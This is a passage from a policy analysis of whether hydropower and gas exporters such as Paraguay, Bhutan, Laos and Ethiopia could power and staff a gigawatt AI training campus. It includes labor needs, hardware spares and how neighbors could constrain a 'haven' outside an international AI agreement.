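Lenovo recommends keeping spare trays on site equal to at least 2% of those in use. A tray is a slim server holding four chips, and each rack has 18. A campus with 5,900 racks would need about 2,100 spares, which weigh around 60 tonnes and would fill half a plane. If 5% of the chips failed permanently each year, the campus would lose about 21,000, or 58 a day, and the chips in the spare trays would last about five months. Some repairs also involve replacing more than the broken part. For example, the main processor can't be unplugged from its board, so technicians have to replace the whole board.

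An embargo would therefore degrade the campus slowly. With no replacements, about 86% of the chips would still work after three years, provided technicians could move good parts between trays. Shortages of pumps, switches and optical connectors could idle more chips, but a careful developer would stockpile these parts.

The larger problem would be losing access to new hardware. If chips keep becoming 40% more efficient each year, after three years a rival with new chips could do 2.7 times as much computing on the same power. To stay at the frontier, a haven would have to replace thousands of racks every few years, buying them from the same few suppliers, whose governments could block the sales with export controls.

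## Workers to build and run the campus

Labor is the last of the six tests. A gigawatt campus needs roughly 5,000 workers at the peak of construction and several hundred permanent staff afterwards. Few small countries have that many qualified people available, so most of the workers would have to come from abroad.

### Trades and headcounts

Contractors build a large campus hall by hall, and every hall goes through the same stages.

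| Stage | Work | Main trades |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | clearing, leveling, drains, foundations | machine operators, concrete crews, truck drivers |
| Shell | steel frame, walls, roof | ironworkers, crane operators, roofers |
| Power and cooling | substations, cables, switchgear, pipes, chillers | electricians, high-voltage crews, pipefitters, welders |
| Fit-out | racks, fiber, coolant connections | electricians, pipefitters, fiber splicers, technicians |
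| Commissioning | load tests, first switch-on | test engineers, specialists from the equipment makers |

The halls are built in overlapping stages, so electricians can move from one to the next. In September 2026, three halls at Hyperion, Meta's campus in rural Louisiana, were finished except for the last of their cooling equipment, while the ninth was still an outline on the ground, according to Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion*.

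Published headcounts from gigawatt sites don't all count the same thing:

- Abilene: Chow (2026), in *Broken Bones, Lawsuits, and NDAs*, cites Oracle's figure of some 8,000 people and 20 million hours of work on the first campus by June 2026.
- Hyperion: Meta's *One Year In* (2025) gives 3,700 workers and forecasts a peak of 5,000. After Meta enlarged the plan to 5 GW in July 2026, the forecast rose to more than 7,500, according to ConstructConnect, a construction data company.
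- New Carlisle: Hunt (2026) reports that at the height of construction more than twice as many workers as residents passed through the town each day. It has just under 2,000 people, so that was about 4,000 workers.
- Memphis: Briefly's *Elon Musk's xAI celebrates nearly 3,000 headcount at Memphis site* quotes the company as employing almost 3,000 people locally, from engineers to construction crews. That isn't a construction peak, because it mixes builders with permanent staff.

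At 50 hours a week per person, Abilene's 20 million work hours over 25 months average about 3,700 people on site, which is consistent with a peak of around 5,000.

Companies rarely publish a breakdown of their construction crews by trade. A reasonable guess for the busiest months is 35% to 50% electricians, 15% to 20% pipefitters and welders, and 2% to 5% high-voltage specialists. A crew of 5,000 would then include 1,750 to 2,500 electricians, 750 to 1,000 pipefitters and welders, and 100 to 250 high-voltage specialists.

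Even the United States struggles to find that many electricians in one place. The electricians' union branch near Hyperion had 500 members, and nearly all who wanted work already had it (IBEW 2025). Levy (2026) describes building unions scrambling for recruits. In Abilene, a homebuilder told The Texas Tribune that houses now take two months longer to finish than before the data centers came. Developers cope by hiring from other states and wasting less of the electricians' time. For example, equipment at Crusoe's West Texas sites arrived in bulk before the crews needed it, according to ACP, a construction publisher.

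### How fast crews have built

Epoch AI tracks three dates at each site: when clearing or construction is first visible, when the site first operates, and when facility power passes 1 GW. The table gives these dates for four sites, using Epoch AI's usual PUEs to convert IT power to facility power.

| Site | Clearing began | Months to first operation | Months to about 1 GW of facility power |
|---|---|---|---|
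| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | 8 | 15 |
| New Carlisle | February 2024 | 16 | 25 |
| Abilene | May 2024 | 16 | 29 |
| Hyperion (forecast) | December 2024 | 48 | 48 |

Colossus 2 was the fastest partly because xAI already had a building there. It has kept growing, and in late November Epoch AI estimated its IT power at 1,246 MW, more than New Carlisle's. Hyperion's halls have gone up at a fairly normal pace, but a wait for turbines, not labor, is holding the site back. Epoch AI expects no computing there until the end of 2028, when the utility plans to finish two gas plants.

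Some of these dates are partly guesswork. Epoch AI assumes that a hall starts running 150 days after its roof is finished, unless cooling or power equipment is still missing. The June 2025 start date for New Carlisle depends on that assumption. Amazon's cloud chief confirmed about 500,000 running chips there four months later, but the first ones could have started before or after June. Dates are also uncertain because sharp satellite images are sporadic, permits differ from place to place, and companies define "operational" differently.

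Epoch AI's November 2025 forecasts of when New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Abilene would pass 1 GW were two to four months too early. It estimated that the sites it covered would take between 1 and 3.6 years to go from groundbreaking to 1 GW. Estimates for unfinished sites can differ by more than four months. The developer of the Shackelford campus scheduled its first hall for the second half of 2026, according to Construction Owners, while Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* estimated August 2027.

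All of these sites are in the United States, and the clock starts only when the bulldozers arrive, after the developer has found land and often ordered the transformers. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, compare speeds across countries. They estimate the time from project approval to first operation for a 100 MW data center:

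| Country | Months |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 |
| United States | 24 |
| United Kingdom | 34 |
| South Korea | 40 |
| Germany | 42 |

Each figure averages two cases, one with temporary on-site gas power and one that waits for the grid. The American cases are 18 and 30 months. Epoch AI's data gave 13 and 25 months, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues added time because the sites in that data may be unusually fast and because grid queues have since grown. They have only moderate-to-low confidence in their estimates for other countries. They relied heavily on two projects by one developer for their 39-month estimate for a grid-powered site in India. The estimates exclude early planning and the additional year or so a 100 MW site needs to reach full power.

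The ranking mostly reflects permits and grid connections. Germany ranked last despite having far more electricians than the UAE. The UAE ranked first with an almost entirely foreign construction workforce, which is good evidence that a country can build quickly without many builders of its own.

### Permanent staff

Companies' figures for operating jobs vary even more than their construction figures. Abilene's developers guaranteed 57 jobs and expected more than 100, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). Meta promised more than 500 at Hyperion, while the state's development agency, Opportunity Louisiana, lists more than 800. Since the expansion, Meta has promised 1,000 by 2036, according to the radio station KPEL. New Carlisle had 935 full-time employees in December 2025, according to Hunt, when about 626 MW of IT power was running. That is about 1.5 people per megawatt, compared with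 0.2 at the enlarged Hyperion.

Promises made to win tax breaks tend to be cautious, so a count by task is more useful. A post staffed around the clock takes about five people, allowing for weekends and leave. These are rough estimates for the reference load with its own engine plant:

| Task | People |
|---|---|
| Replacing and testing failed computing parts | 160 |
| Running the electrical and cooling systems | 100–150 |
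| Running and servicing the power plant | 100–150 |
| Network and fiber | 80–120 |
| Security | 100 |
| Management, stores, safety, cleaning | 60–100 |
| Total | 600–780 |

The first row uses the failure rate that Meta recorded while training Llama 3. At that rate, 430,000 chips would have about 200 interruptions a day. The row allows four hours of hands-on work for each, which is generous because many need only a restart. The network row uses the size of the fiber team that xAI planned for Memphis, as reported in Oligarch Watch's *Imported talent, local pollution*. A campus on the public grid would need 100 to 150 fewer people.

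At New Carlisle's average pay of about $77,000 a year, the whole staff would cost $46 million to $60 million, or 5% to 7% of the campus's electricity bill.

Most of these jobs can be learned within a year. Amazon Web Services hires trainee technicians at New Carlisle for a 12-month program of work and training, and guards, storekeepers and cable installers need weeks or months of training. The scarce workers are those who can safely switch on high-voltage equipment. xAI's job notice *Electrician, Construction (Colossus)* (2026) requires no education beyond a high school diploma, but it does require three years as a licensed electrician and experience with medium voltage. Crews there work on equipment up to 161 kV.

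An American electrician's apprenticeship takes four or five years. A country that started such a program when it signed the contract would get its first graduates after the campus was finished. It would do better to hire experienced builders from abroad and train its own people for the operating jobs.

The researchers and engineers who run the training can live outside the host country. They start jobs, watch the results and restart failed runs remotely, as staff at OpenAI and Anthropic already do from other cities. At the end of 2024, when Colossus 1 was running in Memphis, the xAI affiliate that managed it had 44 people in its pension plan, compared with 724 at xAI's California company. The gap is large even though some Memphis staff may have been on the California plan.

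Recruitment is easier for a haven because the developer could leave its researchers in any country that would tolerate the work and persuade only the technicians and plant crews to move. But a government that had signed an agreement might forbid its residents from working on such runs remotely. The researchers there would then have to move too, though not necessarily to the host country.

### How the Gulf brings in builders

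In Qatar and the UAE, almost nine in ten residents are foreigners. Contractors recruit builders through agencies in India, Nepal, Bangladesh, Pakistan and other countries, house them in camps and bus them to work. Under the *kafala* sponsorship system, a worker's residence permit depends on the employer. Until recent reforms, Qatari employers could stop most workers from changing jobs or leaving the country.

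The system can supply far more people than a data center needs. The organizers of Dubai's Expo 2020 said that about 200,000 workers spent 240 million hours building the site, 12 times the hours Oracle counted at Abilene. Qatar used about 30,000 foreign workers on its World Cup stadiums alone. A large Gulf contractor could probably staff a gigawatt campus by moving crews from other projects, but it would have to compete for high-voltage specialists.

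Many migrant workers pay recruiters illegal fees and arrive in debt, and human rights groups have documented unpaid wages and heat-related deaths. The UAE bans outdoor work in the early afternoon during summer, which slows construction.

### What a small state would have to arrange

A state without this system would have to set up much of it within a year or so:

- **Housing.** Hyperion's workers filled hotels and rented rooms, and one contractor commissioned a 130-acre complex with more than 300 spaces for mobile homes, according to Goldman (2026), in *Meta’s $27 billion AI data center is causing chaos in small town*. Rents rose, and one family received an eviction notice after paying a day late. A purpose-built camp with 5,000 beds at $30,000 each would cost $150 million. It would need its own water, sewage treatment and kitchens, since workers on 12-hour shifts can't cook for themselves.
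- **Visas and licenses.** The government would need a work permit that covers thousands of people at once, and a quick way to recognize foreign electrical and welding licenses. The simplest route is a special law for the project.
- **Contractors.** The developer would want one main contractor that has built at this scale and can bring its own subcontractors. Turkish, Indian, Chinese and South Korean firms all do this kind of work abroad.
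- **Safety.** Three workers at Abilene broke their legs in separate accidents in 2025, and the site had made 14 emergency calls since December 2024, as Chow found. Oracle told Chow that recorded incidents were about 2.5 times rarer than the industry norm, but declined to share the data. At the usual American rate of about ten deaths a year per 100,000 full-time construction workers, 20 million hours of work would lead to one death. A country with poor safety habits should expect several, and would need a trauma hospital or an aircraft on standby.

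None of this takes longer than the wait for a large transformer, provided the government starts early.

### When labor is a hard limit

Developers can solve most labor problems on a project this expensive by spending more. At $100 an hour, including overtime and contractors' costs, Abilene's 20 million labor hours come to $2 billion, about 6% of the $31.2 billion that Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates for the whole site. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the cost of a one-year delay at about $550 million for a 100 MW data center, or roughly $5.5 billion for a gigawatt. Doubling everyone's pay would therefore be worthwhile if it finished the campus about four and a half months sooner.

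Harder projects have been built in remote and poor places. ExxonMobil and its partners built a gas pipeline and export plant in Papua New Guinea between 2010 and 2014 with a peak workforce of about 21,000. Much of the work was in roadless highlands, where they built an airfield to fly in heavy equipment. Remoteness mostly added time, and having to build an airfield, port or long road for a site could delay the main work by a year or two. That delay would usually rule out "feasible now" but not "feasible with dedicated power".

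Countries with very small populations would find it harder to host a campus. A crew of 5,000 would equal more than a quarter of the people in Palau, a Pacific island state of about 18,000. Richland Parish, where Hyperion stands, has only 20,000 residents, but it can draw on a larger town half an hour away and the rest of the United States. Meta has still committed $1 billion to the parish's roads, water and sewage systems. An island state would have to import everything from doctors to drinking water for the crew, and later find homes for several hundred permanent staff and their families. Flying staff in for a month at a time would remove the need for these homes but require about twice as many people.

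The most serious obstacle is contractors' refusal to come. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that the war with Iran may make it harder for the Gulf to attract grid engineers and construction managers. They cite an estimate that war insurance there rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for $100 million of coverage. They think a short war would delay an Emirati project by about six months and a long one by a year. Sanctions can keep firms away for much longer, as they have in Russia since 2022.

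An agreement on AI could have the same effect if its members barred their companies and citizens from working on the campus. A haven could replace one country's general builder with another's, but it would have much more trouble replacing the few dozen engineers whom turbine and switchgear makers send to test equipment before it first runs. Without these engineers, a developer could still start piston engines, which many independent mechanics understand, but might have to leave a large turbine idle.

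## Hydropower exporters: Paraguay, Bhutan, Laos and Ethiopia

Paraguay, Bhutan, Laos and Ethiopia have big dams, small economies and far more generating capacity than they use at home. Bitcoin miners moved into all four because mining, like AI training, turns cheap electricity into something a company can sell anywhere. A developer who needs a gigawatt would probably consider them too.

| | Paraguay | Bhutan | Laos | Ethiopia |
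|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed capacity | 8,800 MW | 3,700 MW | 12,000 MW | 9,750 MW |
| Peak demand at home | over 5,000 MW | 1,600 MW | about 2,000 MW | about 4,400 MW |
| Average output when water is low | about 4,500 MW | 650–700 MW | about 4,000 MW, mostly sold | about 3,400 MW |
| Export customers | Brazil, Argentina | India | mainly Thailand and Vietnam | Kenya, Djibouti, Sudan, Tanzania |
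| Big loads connected or promised | 1,300 MW of heavy users, 286 MW for AI | 600 MW of bitcoin mines | about 150 MW of mines in late 2025 | mines averaging about 1,070 MW in a normal year |

Installed capacity exceeds peak demand by at least 2,000 MW in each country, but low river flows and export contracts make most of that surplus unavailable. The figures for Laos are rough, as are those for Paraguay's peak demand and low-water output and for Ethiopia's peak demand.

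### Paraguay

Paraguay owns half of Itaipú, a 14,000 MW dam on the Paraná River that it shares with Brazil, and half of Yacyretá, a smaller dam that it shares with Argentina. Under a 1973 treaty, each partner has the right to use half of Itaipú's output and to buy whatever the other doesn't use. For decades Paraguay left most of its half to Brazil.

That surplus is shrinking quickly. Bogarín (2026), in *Itaipú*, reports that the state utility, ANDE, took 12,432 GWh from the dam in the first five months of 2026, 22% more than a year earlier. That is an average of 3,430 MW, up about 620 MW in one year. How much remains for a new customer depends on the rain:

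| Year | Itaipú's output | Average power from Paraguay's half | Left over at the early-2026 rate of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, wetter | 84 TWh | 4,790 MW | 1,360 MW |
| 2024, dry | 67 TWh | 3,820 MW | 390 MW |

In a year like 2023, Paraguay could take back enough power from Brazil to run the whole campus, but in a year like 2024 it would get less than half of what the campus needed. Yacyretá would add some power, but it is on the Paraná, like Itaipu, so its output would also fall when the river is low.

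ANDE's own estimate falls between the two. In October it created a dollar tariff for AI data centers and said it had 750 MW available against requests for 6,000 MW (Bogarín, 2026, *ANDE crea por resolución tarifa para centros de IA y fija requisitos*). A project called Kuntur received 286 MW, leaving 464 MW. ANDE asks applicants for the remainder to provide certification that the site can stay up during maintenance, a contract with a world-class customer, audited accounts and proof that the money is lawful (Bogarín, 2026, *Piden 6.000 MW y quedan 464*). A developer fleeing an international agreement might not have such a customer, although a government that wanted the project could waive that condition.

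Kuntur is the most solid AI project in any of the four countries. In *Paraguay se enchufa a la carrera de la IA*, Ruiz Diaz (2026) says the agreement is ANDE's first large contract with an AI data center and places the planned campus, Iguazú AI City, in Alto Paraná. Itaipú is in the same department, so the power would not have far to travel.

The gigawatt plan is much less advanced. Ammachchi reports in *Taiwan Backs Paraguay's AI Data Center Push* that Taiwan will lend or invest $200 million for a data center near Asunción, the capital, that should open with 10 MW by the end of 2027 and eventually reach 1 GW. The Abilene campus was estimated to cost $31.2 billion, so Taiwan's money would pay for less than 1% of a site that size. Taiwan is talking to Google, Microsoft and Amazon about buying the data center's computing capacity. Paraguay's government is also considering solar parks and a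 power plant that would burn Argentine gas, which suggests that it doesn't expect the dams to supply the full gigawatt.

In Paraguay, Bitcoin miners and some data centers buy power under a special tariff that ANDE, the state utility, says will end permanently on December 31, 2027. The companies want contracts for ten more years, according to *Grandes consumidores de energía piden reglas claras hasta 2037* (Bogarín, 2026). Heavy users of all kinds have contracts for 1,300 MW, so on paper ending the tariff could free more than the reference load.

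The difficulty is that these customers already reduce their use in the evening, when homes and factories need the power. Removing them would free almost nothing at the peak, and so almost no firm capacity. It would free a lot of energy during the rest of the day. Suppose the evening cut lasts four hours:

- A campus that accepted the same cut would lose 17% of its computing time.
- A campus that wanted to run through it would need a 4,000 MWh battery, which would cost about $0.5 billion to $1 billion. Recharging over the other 20 hours would raise its draw to about 1,230 MW, just within the 1,300 MW.
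- A campus that also got the 464 MW still on offer, if that power is firm, would need only about 660 MW from the miners' share, including the power to recharge a battery of about 2,100 MWh.

The last option looks practical, and its battery would cost much less than the chips. But ANDE would have to give one customer all its remaining power and disconnect the miners instead of charging them more. The freed power might not last long either, because ordinary customers would use up a gigawatt in about 20 months if demand on Itaipú kept growing by 620 MW a year.

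Ricardo Canese, a former deputy minister of mines and energy, warns that Paraguay's hydropower could run short by 2030 or sooner (Bogarín 2026, *Electrointensivas*). He objects that the country doesn't make data centers build their own power plants, and expects it to take on about $20 billion of debt as a result. The date is plausible given the growth at Itaipú. A campus that opened in 2028 would need new power plants within a few years.

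Transformers can be delivered by barge up the Paraná and Paraguay rivers, and builders have already moved Itaipú's much heavier turbines into the region by road. Paraguay's fiber connections run through Brazil and Argentina. Its grid is too small to take the campus as a single load, so the developer would need to split it or add equipment to steady the frequency. Paraguay rates "feasible with dedicated power" and is the closest of the four countries to being able to host a cluster.

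### Bhutan

Bhutan has about 3,700 MW of hydropower, but its output falls by around 80% in winter, according to eNCA's *In hydropowered Bhutan, solar starts to rise* (2026). The country sells its summer surplus to India and buys Indian power when the rivers run low. The newest large dam, Punatsangchhu-II, is rated at 1,020 MW, but The Bhutanese's *P II and others 233 MW winter contribution to be wiped out* gives its firm winter output as 199 MW. The older plants supply about 450 MW between them in winter, and some smaller projects bring the total to 683 MW, including 22 MW of solar that produces nothing at the evening peak.

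The figures for last winter come from The Bhutanese's *2025 generation better than 2024 as winter power import starts*, which expected output to bottom out at 650 to 700 MW in December and January while demand passed 1,600 MW. The year before, demand had peaked at 1,026 MW. Adding the reference load gives:

1. Demand of 1,600 MW plus a 1,000 MW campus makes 2,600 MW.
2. Bhutan's own plants supply at most 700 MW of that.
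3. The remaining 1,900 MW has to come from India, which had approved 1,200 MW.

The shortfall is 700 MW. It would be smaller if the 1,600 MW included a large bitcoin mine that the campus could replace. Bitdeer, a mining company, finished a 500 MW mine at Jigmeling in southern Bhutan in December 2025, and the mine was drawing 424 MW by about January, according to The Bhutanese's *500 MW Bitcoin mine generating Bitcoins in Jigmeling*. At that time Bhutan was generating about 700 MW and importing about 500 MW.

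Those numbers allow two readings. If the 500 MW of imports included the mine's supply, the whole country was using about 1,200 MW, and everyone except the mine was using less than 800 MW. If the mine's imports came on top, the country was using about 1,624 MW, almost exactly the forecast. In both cases the forecast of 1,600 MW leaves ample room for the mine. The jump of nearly 600 MW in one year is also hard to explain without it. So the mine is almost certainly in the figure, and the sum changes:

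| Case | Winter demand | Bhutan's output | Imports needed | Compared with the 1,200 MW approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No campus | 1,600 MW | 700 MW | 900 MW | 300 MW under |
| Campus added | 2,600 MW | 700 MW | 1,900 MW | 700 MW over |
| Campus replaces the Jigmeling mine | 2,100 MW | 700 MW | 1,400 MW | 200 MW over |
| Campus also replaces Bitdeer's 100 MW Gedu mine | 2,000 MW | 700 MW | 1,300 MW | 100 MW over |

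These assumptions are favorable because they count both mines at their full rating, although Jigmeling was below it and part of Gedu was under repair, and because they leave no reserve. Even so, Bhutan comes within 100 to 200 MW of a gigawatt once the miners leave, much closer than in the first sum. India could close the gap by raising its approval slightly.

The price of imported power wouldn't stop a developer. The Jigmeling mine was paying around 5 ngultrums per kilowatt-hour, or about 5 US cents. Evening supply would be harder to secure because India discourages exports between 5 and 9 pm. Bhutan covers those hours by holding water behind its dams during the day and releasing it at dusk. That works for a few hundred megawatts but probably not for another thousand megawatts, so the campus would need its own four-hour battery.

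New dams in Bhutan add little winter power. If output falls by 80%, supplying 1,000 MW in January would take about 5,000 MW of new turbines. The head of Druk Green Power, the state generating company, puts the cost at roughly $1.5 million per megawatt, or about $7.5 billion in total. Bhutan agreed in 2008 to reach 10,000 MW by 2020 and has a little over a third of that today. The next large project, the 1,125 MW Dorjilung dam, got its financing in May 2026, and nearly 80% of its energy will go to India (World Bank, 2026).

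Floods also threaten the dams. A flood from the glacial lakes at Thorthormi could reach both Punatsangchhu-II and a 1,200 MW dam under construction on the same river, according to Climate-Diplomacy's *The growing Himalayan risks in Bhutan’s hydropower ties with India*. In August 2026, floods in nearby Nepal damaged at least 15 hydropower plants, and Nepal had to ask India for more electricity.

Bhutan's main AI project is at Gelephu Mindfulness City, a planned economic zone on the Indian border. In June 2026 the zone's authority signed a letter of intent with SATO, a Canadian company, for a campus with 100 MW of firm power that would start at 5 MW and might grow to 500 MW. Bhutan News Network's *GMC collaborates with Canadian tech corp* (2026) notes that SATO runs a single 20 MW site in Québec, reported a loss for the first quarter and still has to find the financing. The two sides hope to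 agree on binding contracts by mid-2027. Bhutan already imports electricity in winter, so the promised firm power would have to come from India during those months.

Gelephu is a good location because heavy equipment could reach it across the Indian plains without climbing Bhutan's landslide-prone roads, and because Bhutan's grid is synchronized with India's, which is big enough to absorb the sudden loss of the campus's load. Bhutan rates "feasible only below a gigawatt". It could supply about 300 MW all year under last winter's import approval, or 800 to 900 MW if it gave up its bitcoin mines.

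### Laos

Laos has the most generating capacity of the four countries but the least control over it. It exports roughly four fifths of its electricity. Foreign companies built most of the large plants to serve one foreign buyer and sold the output in advance for 25 years or more. Nam Theun 2, a 1,075 MW dam, sends about 1,000 MW to Thailand under a contract that runs until 2035. The 1,878 MW Hongsa coal plant, which is 80% owned by Thai companies, sends nearly 1,500 MW there. Both plants have their own high-voltage lines into Thailand.

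Thailand has contracts for about 6,000 MW from Laos and has agreed in principle to buy up to 10,500 MW. Vietnam and Laos set a target of 5,000 MW by 2030, and a 600 MW wind farm in southern Laos began selling to Vietnam in 2025.

Homes and factories in Laos rely on a separate group of mostly smaller plants. These produce much less in the dry season, from about November to May, and the national utility buys power from Thailand, often at a higher price than Laos gets for its exports. A campus on the domestic grid would therefore face a shortage for about half the year, even though Laos exports electricity year-round.

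Cryptocurrency miners arrived in Laos in 2021, when the government licensed several companies to use what looked like surplus hydropower. Their demand reached about 500 MW in 2021 and 2022. Drought led the utility to restrict supply in 2023, and by October 2025 the mines were using about 150 MW. The deputy energy minister said that month that the state planned to stop supplying them by early 2026 and would rather supply power for AI data centers, metal refining and electric vehicles. Redirecting all of the miners' remaining power to one AI site would cover about 15% of the reference load.

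Laos could in theory divert an export plant's output to the campus. Nam Theun 2 produces about 6 TWh a year, two thirds of what the campus needs. Hongsa is a better match because it produces more than enough and, since it burns local coal, runs steadily in the dry season. Diverting its output would mean breaking a contract with Thailand and overriding the plant's Thai owners, who could withdraw staff and spare parts. Thailand could also respond by refusing to sell Laos power in the dry season.

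Chinese firms would most likely build any new plant for the campus. They have built many of Laos's dams, and a Chinese state company has held a majority of the national transmission company since 2021. The railway from southern China to Vientiane, which has carried freight since 2021, makes it easier to bring in equipment, and fiber runs through Thailand, Vietnam and China. But a coal plant like Hongsa takes about five years to build, which is about the longest the "dedicated power" verdict allows, and the campus would then need China's consent as much as it now needs Thailand's. Because no such plant is under way, Laos rates "feasible only below a gigawatt".

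### Ethiopia

Ethiopia more than doubled its generating capacity in seven years, mainly by building the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam on the Blue Nile, which opened in September 2025. *Ethiopia’s Flagship Dam Doubles Power Output, Supplies Half of Country’s Electricity* (Negash, 2026) puts national capacity at 9,752 MW and the dam's share of output at 51%. The utility, Ethiopian Electric Power, plans to generate 32,134 GWh in the year to July 2027, with 44% from the dam, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia to Regulate Dam Water Use As Rain Deficit Raises Power-Generation Concerns* (2026). The dam would therefore average about 1,600 MW, under a third of its 5,150 MW rating. The reference load would use 62% of that average.

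Ethiopia's Bitcoin mines already use about as much power as the reference load. The country legalized industrial mining in 2022 and now has contracts with 39 mining companies, 31 of which are operating. They pay 3.2 US cents per kilowatt-hour and brought in more than $300 million last fiscal year, according to Capital Newspaper's *El Niño drought threatens Ethiopian power supply to crypto miners* (2026). Dividing the revenue by the price gives about 9.4 TWh, or 1,070 MW on average. The newspaper also says that the mines at full capacity use nearly a third of the country's installed capacity, which would be about 3,200 MW. It probably means a third of the country's annual energy, which totaled about 29.5 TWh last year.

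Ethiopia has supplied a gigawatt of computing for a year, spread over 31 customers. Poor rains then reduced the flow of water into its reservoirs by nearly 20%, and the utility cut the miners from 98% of their contracted power to 75%, then 50%, then 23%. At 23%, the 1 GW reference load would have received about 230 MW. In September the utility said it might end the contracts.

Capital Newspaper's *EEP's power export revenue reaches $76.62 million in the first quarter* (2026) reports that export revenue beat its target by 26% in the first quarter of the fiscal year, which began in July, although generation fell 5% short of its own target. Technology companies paid about 6.5 billion birr that quarter, roughly half their quarterly average the year before. Exports took about 9% of generation and earned around 11 cents per kilowatt-hour, if the revenue covers only that quarter's deliveries. That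 is more than three times the price miners paid, which probably explains why the utility protected exports.

An AI developer could afford to outbid Kenya or Djibouti for Ethiopian power, since the reference load would cost just under $1 billion a year at 11 cents per kilowatt-hour. Domestic demand would be harder to displace. Nearly half the population has no electricity, and Xinhua's *Ethiopia warns of potential El Nino impact on hydropower supply* (2026) reports the utility's warning that a long drought could force rotating blackouts. The government would find it hard to keep a foreign campus at full power while cutting off its own towns.

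Ethiopia's power system also has long-standing problems. The Ministry of Water and Energy's *Ethiopian Energy Outlook 2025* (2025) estimates that about 25% of installed capacity was idle because the country lacked the foreign currency to buy spare parts. Repairs would help at peak hours but add little energy in a drought, when water limits generation. Large customers had 39 interruptions a month, totaling 21 hours. A campus with its own high-voltage lines would get more reliable power, but it would still be a very large load on a grid with an estimated peak of about 4,400 MW. This estimate assumes that average demand of about 3,100 MW is 70% of the peak, as in Kenya.

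The Koysha dam, now under construction, is rated at 1,800 MW and should average about 700 MW. If the campus replaced the miners and had first claim on Koysha, it would have far more than a gigawatt in a normal year. In a drought like this one, the miners' 23% would yield about 250 MW and Koysha, with a fifth less water, about 560 MW. With only 810 MW, the campus would have to slow down or find another 190 MW from wind, geothermal steam or the undeveloped gas fields in the east. The Outlook suggests using that gas in dry years.

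Most heavy equipment would come through the port of Djibouti and then by road, as the Renaissance Dam's turbines did. Fiber leaves Ethiopia through Djibouti, Kenya and Sudan, so the Red Sea cable cuts are a concern unless the developer also rents capacity south through Kenya. Ethiopia's large computing loads so far are cryptocurrency mines, and a developer would have to build an AI campus almost from scratch. Ethiopia rates "feasible with dedicated power", with more doubt about drought than in Paraguay.

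### What the miners' experience predicts

Bitcoin mining is the best available test of how these countries would treat an AI campus, and the speed at which it grew is encouraging for developers. The first phase of Bitdeer's Jigmeling mine in Bhutan started in April 2025, and the rest was complete eight months later, though a substation fault held the mine to 424 MW. Ethiopia was supplying miners with about a gigawatt roughly three years after it legalized mining. Governments welcomed the miners because they paid in dollars for power that had few other buyers. Ncube (2026), in *Data Miners Now Pay Ethiopia More for Power Than Its Own Utility*, reports that miners in Ethiopia paid 50.4 billion birr last year, compared with 46 billion from the company that supplies the country's homes and businesses.

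That revenue didn't protect the miners. In all four countries they come last when water is short: Paraguay cuts their power every evening, Bhutan promises them none from January to March, Laos planned to stop supplying them, and Ethiopia cut their supply by three quarters in a few months. Miners employ few voters; Bitdeer's two mines in Bhutan, which total 600 MW, have about 60 Bhutanese staff. An AI campus would employ several hundred people, still very few for a load that size.

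Miners can accept these terms because their machines are cheap. In September, the mining company BitFuFu valued about 13,700 older machines at an 80 MW site in Ethiopia at $1.74 million, or $127 each. A current AI chip, including its share of the rack, costs about $40,000. If the racks in the reference campus cost $18 billion and last five years, running them at 23% for three months would waste about $700 million of their value. A developer would therefore pay far more than a miner for reliable power, through higher prices, batteries or its own power plant.

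BitFuFu's case also shows how a dispute between other companies can put hardware at risk. BitFuFu had paid $4.1 million toward buying the site, according to Capital Newspaper's *BitFuFu evaluates terminating $4.1M Ethiopian bitcoin mining deal amid power dispute* (2026). The site's local owner then fell into a dispute with its power supplier over unpaid bills, and on September 28 the supplier gave the owner ten days to pay before seizing its pledged assets. BitFuFu wasn't a party to the power contract, but its machines were in the building. A developer with $18 billion of racks in a haven would want to own the site and sign the power contract itself.

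### The neighbor's leverage

Much of the electricity that hydropower exporters sell is under contract, and much of the rest is generated in the wet season, so large exports don't necessarily mean a country has power to spare. A host that kept this electricity for itself would be taking it from a neighbor, and neighbors vary greatly in their ability to object.

India has the most leverage over a campus in Bhutan. It is the only foreign buyer of Bhutan's hydropower, and Climate-Diplomacy reports that electricity brings in about 40% of Bhutan's export earnings and 36% of government revenue. India also financed most of the debt on the dams. Even without using that leverage, India could stop a campus by not selling power in winter. Bhutan had to import electricity from November 18, 2024 to April 27, 2025.

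Thailand has similar influence over Laos, though Laos could turn to China. Brazil has less influence over Paraguay, because the Itaipú treaty entitles Paraguay to use its half of the dam's electricity. Brazil would have to object through the dam's joint management or through trade. Argentina could also delay equipment shipments, because Paraguay's river route to the sea passes through it.

Ethiopia, by contrast, depends less on its customers than they do on it. Kenya's evening supply already falls short, even counting 200 MW of imports that are largely Ethiopian. Djibouti is the exception because it handles most of Ethiopia's trade, so it could respond to a power cutoff by holding up a shipment of transformers.

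Some of these countries would need a neighbor's consent to run a gigawatt-scale cluster, so an agreement on AI would need fewer signatures. Bhutan could not run a gigawatt through the winter without India's consent, so if India signed, it could restrict Bhutan even if Bhutan did not sign. Laos would be restricted in the same way if both Thailand and China signed. Paraguay and Ethiopia could power a campus without a neighbor's permission, so they would have to sign the agreement themselves.

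## Oil and gas exporters: the Gulf states, Central Asia, North Africa and Argentina

Oil and gas exporters rarely run short of fuel, but many have too few power plants to spare a gigawatt in their hottest or coldest weeks. The table applies the formula for spare firm capacity to ten of these countries, using round numbers for 2024 and 2025. The calculation keeps a 15% reserve and counts no solar capacity, and any of the results could be wrong by 1,000 MW or more. The last column compares each country's gas output with the 1.9 billion cubic meters a year that an on-site plant would burn.

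| Country | Installed capacity (MW) | Peak demand (MW) and season | Spare firm capacity at the peak (MW) | Gas output (billion cubic meters a year) | Share one campus would burn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 47,000 | 33,000, summer | 2,500 | 57 | 3% |
| Saudi Arabia | 98,000 | 75,000, summer | 1,000 | 120 | 2% |
| Qatar | 12,000 | 9,500, summer | −600 | 180 | 1% |
| Kuwait | 20,000 | 17,600, summer | −2,200 | 14 | 14% |
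| Oman | 11,500 | 8,000, summer | 700 | 42 | 5% |
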